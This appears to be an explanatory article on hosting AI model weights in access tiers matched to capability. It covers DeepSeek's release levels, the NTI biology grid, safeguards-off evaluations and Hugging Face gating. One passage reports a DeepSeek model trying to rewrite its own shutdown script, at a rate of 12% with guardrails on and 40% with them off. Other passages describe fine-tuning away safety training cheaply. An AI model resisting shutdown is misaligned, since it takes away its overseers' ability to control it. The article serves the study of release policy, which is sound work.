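# Hosting AI model weights in access tiers matched to capability

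## What hosting tiers are and why they are proposed

A hosting tier is a set of conditions that a person must meet before downloading an AI model's files. The loosest tier has no conditions, while in the strictest a reviewer looks at who is asking, where they work and what they want the model for. Proposals for tiered hosting tie the conditions to what the model can do, so anyone could download a small translation model, but only people who have passed some check could download a model that can break into computer systems.

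### Weights, hubs and copies

A model's most important files hold its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Finding good values for them is the expensive part of building a model. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished files can run and alter the model for a tiny fraction of that.

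An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Such models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some, including Meta, attach licence conditions that open-source software would not carry.

A model hub is a website that stores and distributes models that other people upload. Hugging Face is the main one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counted more than 200,000 text-generation models there in July 2025. Many uploads are versions of someone else's model that users have fine-tuned (trained a little further on their own examples), merged with another model or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a large share of the models in public repositories derive in this way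 from comparatively few original releases.

The alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests and receive answers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The choice between the two arrangements may matter little to someone who only wants a question answered, but it leaves the developer in a very different position when something goes wrong.

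A company can switch off a model it hosts or fix it for every user at once, but it can't do either to a copy someone else has downloaded. Hubs such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their own sites, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual misusers. More determined misusers can look for a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

A chat model refuses to help with a cyberattack because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo that. Toh and Jain report that one group of researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and that another did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken the refusals. Researchers have also removed protections from a hosted model through the fine-tuning service that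 its developer sold, but the developer of a hosted model can notice the attempt and close the account. It can also run filters outside the model, as Anthropic does to screen requests about hacking and biological weapons. Those filters are not included in a downloaded file, a point that *Media Monitor* (2026) reports from an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute.

Developers are working on weights that resist this treatment. The most promising method so far is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which this held up against hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They say it is still unclear how well any of these methods works against real attackers.

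The last difference is that a host can monitor how a model is used. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a host can require a login, limit how fast an account sends requests, and block the account, whereas use on private hardware is hard or impossible to monitor. The paper adds that someone who has the file may still be unable to run it. Even in a slimmed-down form, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's biggest open model at the time, needed at least eight data-centre processors, which cost about $200,000. That rules out someone with only a laptop, but not someone who can rent the machines by the hour, and a small model distilled from a DeepSeek system already ran on a personal computer.

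*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable weights apart: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor use. Better engineering could not remove the risks these properties create without also removing benefits. For example, a hospital that wants to keep patient records off other people's servers wants the weights because nobody else can see what it does with them, and a criminal wants them for the same reason.

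### The four tiers

Tiered hosting accepts that a copy, once handed over, is gone, and tries to control who receives one.

| Tier | What the user has to do before downloading | What the host then knows |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Nothing | Little beyond the number of downloads |
| Click-through | Log in, share contact details and accept terms; approval is automatic | Whatever the user typed in |
| Identity-verified | Prove their real identity | Who the user is, but not what the user intends |
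| Vetted-researcher | Pass a review of the person, the institution and the purpose | Who the user is, who employs them and what they say they will do |

The work of running a tier grows quickly from one row to the next. Software can run the click-through tier by itself and do much of an identity check, but judging whether a research purpose is genuine takes a person with some knowledge of the field. Hosted access is the option left when a developer decides that nobody outside should hold a copy of the weights, so it is not a fifth row.

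All four sets of conditions apply at the moment of download. After that, an approved researcher has the same file that a public download would have delivered, and only the researcher's promises and precautions protect it. Promises alone have a poor record. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models, which the licence expressly forbade. A holder is a person or institution with permission to keep restricted weights, and a leak occurs when restricted weights reach people without permission.

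### Graded release before 2024

The idea of releasing a model in stages dates from 2019. That February, OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and held back the larger ones. It released bigger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. According to Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, the purpose was to give researchers time to study each version before the next appeared. OpenAI limited access by date, and by the end of the year anyone could get every version.

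Meta tried deciding applicant by applicant who could have its model weights. In May 2022 it offered OPT-175B to people who applied for it. In February 2023 it announced that it would grant access to LLaMA case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. LLaMA's weights were circulating online about a week after Meta began taking requests. BigScience, a coalition of volunteer researchers working with Hugging Face, had already released its multilingual model BLOOM openly in the summer of 2022. In July 2023 Meta made LLaMA 2 free to download for research and commercial use.

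The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Brammer's own study that December. It set out seven levels of access. At level 0, nobody outside the developer has access to the model. Levels 1 to 3 cover published papers and two kinds of API, level 4 is gated download, level 5 is download without a gate, and at level 6 everything is released. The distinction between levels 4 and 5 is the important one for hosting tiers, because participants in the debate had until then mostly treated all downloads alike.

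A working group then judged how much risk each level carried. It rated gated and non-gated downloads the same for malicious use, at medium-high, but rated gated downloads slightly better on the risk of developers cutting corners to keep up with rivals. Brammer expected gating to do little to stop misuse, partly because gated models might leak. The ratings came from interviews, surveys and discussion among experts, so they are informed opinion rather than measurement. Level 4, the gated level, was also very broad. It covered both sites that ask for a free account and sites that make users apply, a range now split into click-through, identity-verified and vetted-researcher tiers. The 2023 ratings therefore can't be used to compare strict gates with lax ones.

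### Three positions

The argument became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

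The letter's signatories want weights to stay public. They argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so network defenders need models of comparable strength, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think this is a reason to test models and act on demonstrated harms. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions on open models", and do not discuss gates as such.

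*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues mainly that restricting access to one model doesn't control access to the capability. Its evidence is Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which Anthropic offered in April 2026 only to a small group of organisations. Within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results on the same code by running many older open-weight models in parallel. R Street counts tiered access among the policies that send users elsewhere, increasingly to Chinese models. The example is a good one, but it proves less than R Street claims. Mythos was a hosted model, so the case provides no evidence about whether gated downloads leak. The two firms were also searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching without that lead.

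Supporters of graded tiers think openness should be decided model by model. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels want it to depend on a risk assessment of each model, with more capable models shared under conditions and some withheld where there is a credible threat of misuse. Some developers committed to open weights have also moved in this direction. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Supporters of tiers can still value openness. Elizabeth Seger's 2023 paper with colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and suggested staged and gated release instead, but she told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the best argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

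The third position is that the most capable models should stay on their developers' servers. Toh and Jain, who state it most plainly, would publish the weights of modest models made for teaching, allow gated downloads for some of the stronger ones, and keep frontier models off public download, with access through hosted interfaces or formal agreements for vetted organisations. They argue that a developer who publishes weights can no longer intervene, and that a safety test on the original model is a poor guide to the safety of altered versions.

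In a statement posted on Anthropic's site on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, asks for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and leaves the question of how risky open models are to the results. He does not ask for hosted-only access, although the press often presents him as the leader of this camp and Anthropic keeps its own Claude models hosted. The company also published a report in September 2026 calling GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, a major cyberattack risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks open weights may carry more risk, because guardrails are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He also doubts the letter's claim about defenders, and gives biology as his example, where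 a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years. He does not say what should happen to the weights of a model that fails the testing.

The second and third positions overlap more than they seem to. Toh and Jain also have graded tiers, with a hosted tier at the top. The disagreement is over whether a model can be too dangerous for public download but still safe enough for a few hundred approved outsiders to keep copies.

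### What the disagreement turns on

Part of this is about values, such as how much concentrated power a person will accept for a given amount of safety. Three parts are factual, and a hypothetical case helps explain them. Suppose a developer has a model with strong cyber capability. In the first month, 10,000 people request the weights. The developer approves 300 holders. Everyone expects someone else to release an equally capable open-weight model after six months.

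Access restrictions may fail. The developer now has copies of the weights in 300 places, and a single leak could make the restricted model public. Expecting a leak does not favour either of the rival camps. Someone who is sure the weights will leak can conclude either that the developer should publish them or that it should never have handed out a copy.

It is unclear whether verification is affordable. Ten thousand requests in a month is more than 300 a day, and someone has to pay for checking them. Institutional letterhead can't reliably distinguish security researchers from fraudsters, since some researchers have no letterhead and a fraudster's may look excellent. Verification also loses applicants who give up halfway, though that loss is harder to measure.

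Restricting access for six months is useful if software makers use the time to fix the flaws the model can find. It is much less useful if attackers can assemble the same capability from older models in the meantime, as R Street expects. The value of the delay therefore depends partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but a large amount in total.

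## Matching capability levels to tiers

A host has to turn a set of test results into one rule about who may download the weights. Most designs first assign the model a capability level in each dangerous domain, such as cyberattack or biology. The level is the model's assessed ability in that domain, which testers determine by comparing its test results with a threshold. A list written in advance then sets the access conditions for each level.

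Thresholds can be absolute or relative. A model crosses an absolute threshold when it can do a specified task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network unaided. It crosses a relative threshold when it outperforms models that people can already get. DeepSeek relies mostly on relative thresholds, and the policy it published on 3 December 2026 is detailed enough for readers to trace how a test leads to a decision.

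### DeepSeek's levels

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model itself. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's evaluators assess in each domain what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the safety measures available in a given release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to show why ability and tendency need separate assessments, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

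When the danger is human misuse, a model's tendency to cause harm matters less for downloadable weights than for a hosted model, because anyone who has the weights can train that tendency in. It still matters for loss of control, where the concern is what the model does without being asked.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference sets of existing models. One contains open-weight models, and the other contains frontier models, which are the leading closed systems that people use through an API.

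| Level in a domain | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest model in the open-weight set | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the frontier set | A red-line analysis, strict safety measures, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and explicit approval from the company's ethics committee |
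| L3 | At least as strong as the frontier set | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a safety margin that the company has recorded internally |

A red line is an amount of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, however strong its rivals' models are. At L2, the company prioritizes safety measures that keep working after release, so it cannot rely on its own website's filters.

Press accounts differ on which models must be tested without guardrails. 程 lists this testing among the L2 conditions, while 刘 reports that it applies to every model proposed for open release. The stricter version makes more sense because DeepSeek can't know that a downloadable model belongs in L1 until someone has tested it in the form people will download.

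The levels apply to each domain separately because a model with mediocre overall scores can still lead in one dangerous field. Suppose the hypothetical model from the previous section, strong at cyberattack and weak at biology, scores 72 out of 100 for cyber and 20 in each of the other domains. The strongest open-weight model scores 60 for cyber and 50 in the rest. The example model's average is 33 and the open-weight model's is 52.5, so a scheme based on averages would not restrict it. But being bad at biology doesn't make the model less useful to a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network. A model's highest level in any domain must therefore determine its tier. If the frontier models score 80 for cyber, the example model is L2.

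The ethics committee signs off on this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. 刘 reports that they come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee invites outside experts when needed. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the people who run the safety evaluations are supposed to be independent of those who manage releases. Each model card, the public document that accompanies a release, must list the risk domains evaluated and the reasons for publishing.

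Anyone with enough hardware can check whether a new DeepSeek model was fairly labelled L1 by running it against the strongest open-weight model. Outsiders cannot check the margin at L3, the strictest level, in the same way, because DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis, so that level depends most on trusting the company.

DeepSeek's levels also don't give a host a ready-made set of tiers, because they determine only whether DeepSeek publishes the weights, not who gets them. DeepSeek offers a hosted service and a public download, mostly under the very permissive MIT licence, with no option in between. Under its policy, either all 10,000 people who requested the example model's weights would get them, or none would. The policy leaves room for gated access only in its instruction to consider a staged release.

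### The NTI grid for biological tools

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a design that does have gates. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs in biology. It crosses four risk levels with two types of access.

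| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

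The API column is the full-model column moved down by one row. In this design, keeping the weights on a server therefore offsets exactly one risk level, on the grounds that the host can watch for odd patterns of use and keep its guardrails in place. Carter and Butchello also see the API as the fairer option for the many users who lack the computers or the expertise to run a downloaded model.

Translated into hosting tiers, level 1 is the public tier, level 2 is roughly the identity-verified tier, and levels 3 and 4 belong with vetted researchers. The click-through tier has no obvious place. A gate that accepts whatever the user types in doesn't make anyone identifiable. (How a host would check identity and legitimacy is a separate problem.)

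Developers assign the risk level largely by reasoning about what the tool is for. They start from a list of eight tool categories with misuse scenarios for each, which Carter and Butchello adapted from work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Developers should then consider a higher level if the model was trained on new experimental data instead of public data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

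The examples show how these factors trade off. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is level 1. A large foundation model trained on sequences from across the living world is level 2, despite its breadth, because nobody has validated its output in the laboratory. A narrow model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it escapes existing immunity is level 3. Level 4 would include a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and supported by new experiments that confirm how different variants behave.

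The level 2 example is debatable because a downloader could carry out laboratory validation later, and a successful result would raise the tool's risk level after the weights had already gone to a broad group of users. Carter and Butchello do say that developers should revisit their guidance as experience builds up, and that a proper assessment would involve people who know how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck. Most academic developers have no access to such people, so the list of factors is a substitute. Its advantage is that developers can use it before training, when there is still time to plan for an API.

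Two further parts of the framework apply to other kinds of model. First, licences get stricter as access does. A level 1 tool can have an ordinary open-source licence, a level 2 licence should allow sharing only with other legitimate users, and level 3 and 4 licences should forbid any further sharing and preferably be signed by the user. Second, restricting access to the weights may be useless if the code and training data are public, because a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. This is a realistic threat for a small protein model, but few people could afford to do it for a general model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

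Carter and Butchello based the framework on expert opinion, drawing on six interviews about existing access schemes, another fifteen about their draft, and an online workshop in September 2025. The general arrangement does have precedents. Partly for commercial reasons, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through an API, but reserves the weights for people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

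### Two looser designs

*Beyond the Binary* and MAIAM both cover AI models in general and are less mechanical. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues make wider release depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Read strictly, this requires the developer to prove that a model is safe, which it can't do just by pointing to a competitor's model. DeepSeek's policy requires no red-line analysis if its model is weaker than the best open-weight model.

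MAIAM, with its public, gated and hosted tiers, is the easiest of the four designs to explain to a user and probably the hardest to apply to the example model. Someone would have to decide whether a model that excels only at hacking counts as a frontier model. If it does, it stays on a server, except perhaps for organisations that sign an agreement. If it doesn't, it goes behind a download gate. The NTI grid as written covers only biology, so it wouldn't cover the example model's hacking ability. If it were extended to cyber capability, it would give a clearer answer than MAIAM, since a high-risk model could go only to people with a specific project that needed it.

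Toh and Jain warn that a safety test on the original model is a poor guide to altered versions, and their warning applies to all of these designs. If the test measures how well the model behaves instead of what it is able to do, the model will be assigned the wrong capability level and therefore the wrong tier.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A safeguards-off evaluation tests a model with its refusals and filters removed, as a downloader could run it. The American company Thinking Machines ran one before releasing Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists Inkling as a general-purpose model that takes text, images and audio, with a licence that lets anyone build on it.

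Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the design, which the company also applied to a smaller version of the model. The company's staff first tested the models for dangerous knowledge and for the ability to use it in realistic settings. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks that required operating software tools, and harmful prompts paired with innocent lookalikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then got early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out abilities relevant to cyberattack and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.

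None of that removes the refusals, which could mask dangerous capabilities, so Thinking Machines added a fine-tuning study. It trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for weapons and cyber capability. The variants' scores did not jump, they gave no new help with these tasks, and they stayed comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

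The design is sound, and the result is plausible for a model that its developer describes as short of the frontier. But the company's account gives no scores, so a reader can't tell whether "comparable" means slightly behind or slightly ahead of the best open-weight model, which is the difference between L1 and L2 in DeepSeek's scheme. Training a model to comply is also a fairly mild attack. A determined group could also train it on material from the dangerous field, which would add skill as well as reduce refusals.

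DeepSeek's own test may be milder still. Both 刘 and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* describe it as removing the hosted service's filters, and neither mentions training away the model's own refusals. If those refusals remain, the test shows how the model responds to an ordinary downloader but could miss what someone with a little money and skill could get it to do.

Removing just the outer filters can change a result substantially. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to evaluate one of its models, and the findings came out about a week before the policy. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 12% with the provider's guardrails active and 40% without them. Downloadable weights come without those guardrails, so a host that used the lower figure to assign them a tier would understate the rate for the model its users receive.

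Because refusals are easy to remove, a developer who wants a lower level for its model has to change what the model knows. Thinking Machines suspects that filtering the training data could lower the biology level, since much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents. The company calls this an open research question, because a model that reasons well may work out what the developer left out. Lowering the cyber level looks harder still, because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. Filtering probably can't move the example model into a looser tier.

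### Absolute and relative thresholds

Most large developers' safety policies use absolute thresholds, which don't depend on what competitors have already released. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching capabilities that could enable severe or catastrophic harm. As a model gets closer, they promise stronger protection for its weights and tighter controls on its use, and they set conditions for halting if those measures fall short.

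Relative thresholds are easier to apply, since comparing two models takes less theory than deciding how much hacking ability would be catastrophic. The objection is that they let risk rise gradually. In the earlier example with invented cyber scores, the best open-weight model scores 60 and the frontier is at 80. If the red line is at 90, a developer might publish a model that scores 72 after a proper L2 review. The best open-weight score is now 72, so the next developer can publish a model that scores 71 as L1 with no red-line analysis, although the same model would have needed one a week earlier. Later releases score 80 and 88, but by then the frontier has moved past 88, so none of them counts as L3. Open models have risen from 60 to within two points of the red line, though no single release added more than 12.

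The problem is worse with several developers, because the least cautious one effectively sets the standard for the rest. If one careless company publishes a model that scores 95, everyone else's threshold rises to 95 too.

The reply is based on marginal risk. Once the model that scores 95 is available for download, attackers can use it, so withholding a different model that scores 94 protects nobody and deprives defenders and researchers of a model they might have preferred. Thinking Machines makes this argument about Inkling, noting that people could already download models of similar or greater strength and that defenders already had to cope with them.

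This reply is a good defence of developers who follow others, but not of the one who goes first, because publishing a model stronger than anything available adds real marginal risk. A relative scheme therefore needs an absolute limit for releases that raise the baseline. DeepSeek's red-line analysis at L2 and L3 is an attempt at one, and 程 reports that its evaluators must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. That record is useful, but it can only stop risk from building up gradually if some total counts as too high, and DeepSeek has not published such a figure.

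A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still add risk if more people can use it. For example, a model that needs $200,000 of hardware and one that runs on a laptop might both score 60 on the same test, but many more people could use the laptop model. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or handling of images and audio made harmful abilities easier to use. A second model of equal strength also makes it pointless for hubs to take down the first.

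### How uncertainty changes the tier

So far the example model has had a cyber score of exactly 72, but real tests give estimates. Suppose the cyber test has 100 tasks, of which the example model solves 72, the strongest open-weight model 60 and the best frontier model 80. If the tasks are a random sample of what an attacker might want done, a success rate p measured on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 4.5 percentage points for the example model. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin.

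| Tasks in the test | Lead over the strongest open-weight model | Shortfall against the frontier model | Levels the result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points, ± 13 | 8 points, ± 12 | L1, L2 or L3 |
| 400, with the same success rates | 12 points, ± 7 | 8 points, ± 6 | L2 |

A test with 100 tasks sounds respectable, yet here it can't rule out any of the three levels. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margins and settles the matter. (These figures treat the models' errors as independent. When all the models attempt the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison will usually do better.)

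Suppose a host makes L1 models public, opens L2 models to anyone with a verified identity, and restricts L3 models to vetted researchers. None of the four designs specifies this mapping, but it is a natural way to combine DeepSeek's levels with the NTI gates. If the host uses the best estimate of a model's level, it puts the example model in the identity-verified tier after either test. If it uses the worst level the evidence allows, it puts the model in the vetted-researcher tier after the 100-task test, and in the identity-verified tier only after the 400-task test.

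The cautious rule is safer because a host can loosen a restriction at any time but can't undo the publication of weights. It also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, since a developer who wants a looser tier can qualify for it by running more tasks. Under the best-estimate rule, a developer with a borderline model would do better to run a small test and hope for a lucky result. The drawback of the cautious rule is that legitimate users have to wait for the extra testing, and with 10,000 requests in the first month, there would be many of them.

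Even with more tasks, a score is closer to a lower bound on a model's capability than an upper bound, because testers have limited time and tools. If a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. An attacker running a downloaded copy can make as many attempts as they can pay for in electricity. Repeated attempts help the reference models too, so this matters less for a relative threshold than for a red line, where a model that seemed safely below the limit may be past it.

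There is no settled practice for choosing a tier when capability estimates are uncertain. DeepSeek's evaluators must record how uncertain their estimates are and why, but the accounts of the policy contain no rule for turning that uncertainty into a stricter level. Thinking Machines lists the effect of uncertainty on release decisions as an open question. The example model has only the 100-task result, with no allowance for repeated attempts, so the defensible starting point is the vetted-researcher tier. In this case, that means 300 approved holders out of 10,000 applicants.

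## The access gates that model hubs already offer

A host that approves 300 people out of 10,000 needs a way to let only those 300 download the files. Hugging Face already has a feature for this, called gating, which any publisher can switch on. The company presents it as a tool for fairly mild purposes, which are much easier to meet than keeping a cyberattack model away from criminals. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the guide to the feature, mentions giving people early access to a research model before its wider release. Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends access requests to publishers who need to track users for licensing or privacy reasons.

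### How gating works on Hugging Face

Models on Hugging Face are ungated by default, but the publisher can turn on a gate in the model's settings. Anyone who wants the files must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the publisher. They have to make this request in a browser, but afterwards they can download the files with a script that uses a token from their account. The hub grants access only to individuals, so each member of a laboratory is supposed to make a separate request.

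The publisher chooses either automatic or manual approval. Under automatic approval, the default, users get the files as soon as they click the button, which makes this the purest version of the click-through tier. Under manual approval, each request waits in a queue until the publisher accepts or rejects it, and the hub emails the publisher about new requests either immediately or daily. At five minutes per request, reading the example model's first month of requests would take about 830 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for five people.

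Publishers can add their own questions, using text boxes, tick boxes, dates, menus and a list of countries. In Hugging Face's sample form, users give their company and country, choose research, education or "other" as their purpose, and tick a box promising non-commercial use. The guide describes no check on the answers, so it's up to the publisher to notice if, for example, an applicant falsely enters a well-known university as their company.

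A publisher who wants a real check can run it outside Hugging Face, which lets scripts accept and reject access requests. Meta used this kind of arrangement when it first released Llama 2, taking applications on its own website. Other publishers approve users once they have paid. An identity check could work the same way, with the applicant giving the checking service a Hugging Face username and a script granting that username access if the check succeeds. The publisher must have chosen manual approval, because otherwise the applicant will have the files before the check begins.

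Some of the default settings are risky for restricted weights. Members of the publishing organisation don't have to request access unless the publisher ticks an extra option, and even then administrators and the repository's creator keep direct access. Paying organisations can also put several models behind one gate, as Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains. A user approved for one model in the collection gets all the others, including any added later. A host with several tiers would therefore need a separate collection for each, or someone approved for a harmless model could later receive a dangerous one without anybody deciding to grant access.

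### Withdrawing access

Publishers can withdraw access at any time without notice, even from users the hub approved automatically. They can do this in three ways.

| Publisher's action | What happens to the user's request | Whether the user can ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | It goes back into the queue for review | There is no need, since the original request is still open |
| Reject | It is closed, and the user sees a notice of rejection on the model's page | No |
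| Reset | It is void, and the user gets an email about it | Yes, after agreeing to the terms again |

The reset option is recent. Hugging Face's guide did not include it in June 2026, but did by October.

All three actions stop the user from downloading the files again, but none affects a copy the user already has. Suppose the host of the example model discovers in the third week that one of its 300 holders lied on the form. If that person downloaded the weights on the first day, withdrawing their access will only keep them from getting an updated version. Withdrawal is a real remedy only against people who have approval but haven't yet downloaded the weights.

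The publisher can also download an access report listing each applicant's username, full name, email address and status, plus the times of the request and the review. These fields record who had permission but not who downloaded the files, so if the example model's weights appeared on a file-sharing site, the host would have 300 names and no way to narrow them down. Hugging Face seems to have more data than it shares, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used its internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. A hub could presumably give publishers a list of who had downloaded the files.

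Even that list wouldn't be enough to identify which person on it leaked the weights. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) raises the possibility of slightly changing the weights in each downloaded copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the person who received it. Hugging Face's gate doesn't do this.

### Kaggle's version

Kaggle, a Google-owned site best known for data science competitions, also distributes models, and its gates are similar. Google tells users who want Gemma, its family of open-weight models, to log in to Kaggle, click a request button, fill in a consent form and accept the terms.

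Getting access to Llama on Kaggle takes longer. According to Meta's instructions, users first accept the licence on Meta's website, then request access on Kaggle, which might take a few days to arrive. They must use the same email address on both sites. This ties the signed licence to a particular account, which is useful for record-keeping, but it doesn't establish whose account it is.

### How common gates are

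Few model downloads go through a gate. Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to label 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which accounted for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. In 2025, gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in this group. For 2.4% of downloads, users only had to accept conditions, and for the other 1.2% they also had to share information.

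The paper describes gating as on the rise, and gating is more common now than its average across all earlier years, but the recent trend is less clear. The share of downloads behind the lighter kind of gate was zero through 2022, rose to 1.0% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024, then fell to 2.4% in 2025.

These figures are weak evidence of how strict the gates were, because the annotators' labels don't separate automatic approval from manual. They also understate the use of gated models, because downloading an ungated copy from another account counts as an ungated download. The undercount could be large, since three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

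### What users complain about

Few downloads involve a gate, but users often discuss gates. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models. Half the threads concerned general-purpose language models and half multimodal models, which also handle material such as images and audio. Permission to access a model was the most common of 58 topics, with 85 threads, compared with 61 on how to call a model from code and 53 on the quality of its output.

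Access came up in 69 of the 331 threads about general-purpose models but in only 16 of the 331 about multimodal ones, where it ranked seventh. Liu and colleagues trace most of the access threads to Meta's Llama family, which supplied 7 of the 21 general-purpose models and 2 of the 17 multimodal ones. The study therefore largely describes how one company ran its gates. It also can't provide a refusal rate, because users who get the files at once have little reason to start a thread.

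Users objected mainly to unexplained refusals and unpredictable waits. One applicant, who had supplied only a name and an affiliation, didn't know whether the problem was the name or the words "independent researcher". Another, who was used to getting permission in under two hours, had been waiting three days for Llama 4.

The hub's design makes unexplained refusals likely. Publishers can give a reason of up to 200 characters when they reject a request, but they don't have to. Rejected users can't send a corrected form. In 2026, several people who had failed to get SAM 3 or SAM 3.1, Meta's models for picking out objects in images, posted public appeals instead. In one appeal, *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China and asked whether Meta needed more information. Outsiders can't tell whether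 Meta objected to the form, the project or the country.

Hugging Face gives rejected applicants little chance to appeal. According to a reply in the company's forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, the publisher's staff make access decisions and the hub doesn't, in principle, intervene. A host that expects to turn down 9,700 people would do well to reserve rejection for final decisions, use the reset option for forms that an applicant could fix, and give a reason every time.

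Some requests stall because the gate is split between two websites. Shao's *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face* describes an applicant who had Meta's approval from its own site but still couldn't open the files on the hub. In *Waiting for access for 2 weeks*, scottgeng00 had requested a Google model on Hugging Face in December 2024 and heard nothing. Google's staff apologised and sent a link to a consent form on Kaggle, which had to be completed before the Hugging Face request could go through. These are individual cases, but the problem could easily recur with any host that does its checking outside the hub, as the example model's host probably must, because it has two systems to keep in sync.

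### Ungated copies of gated models

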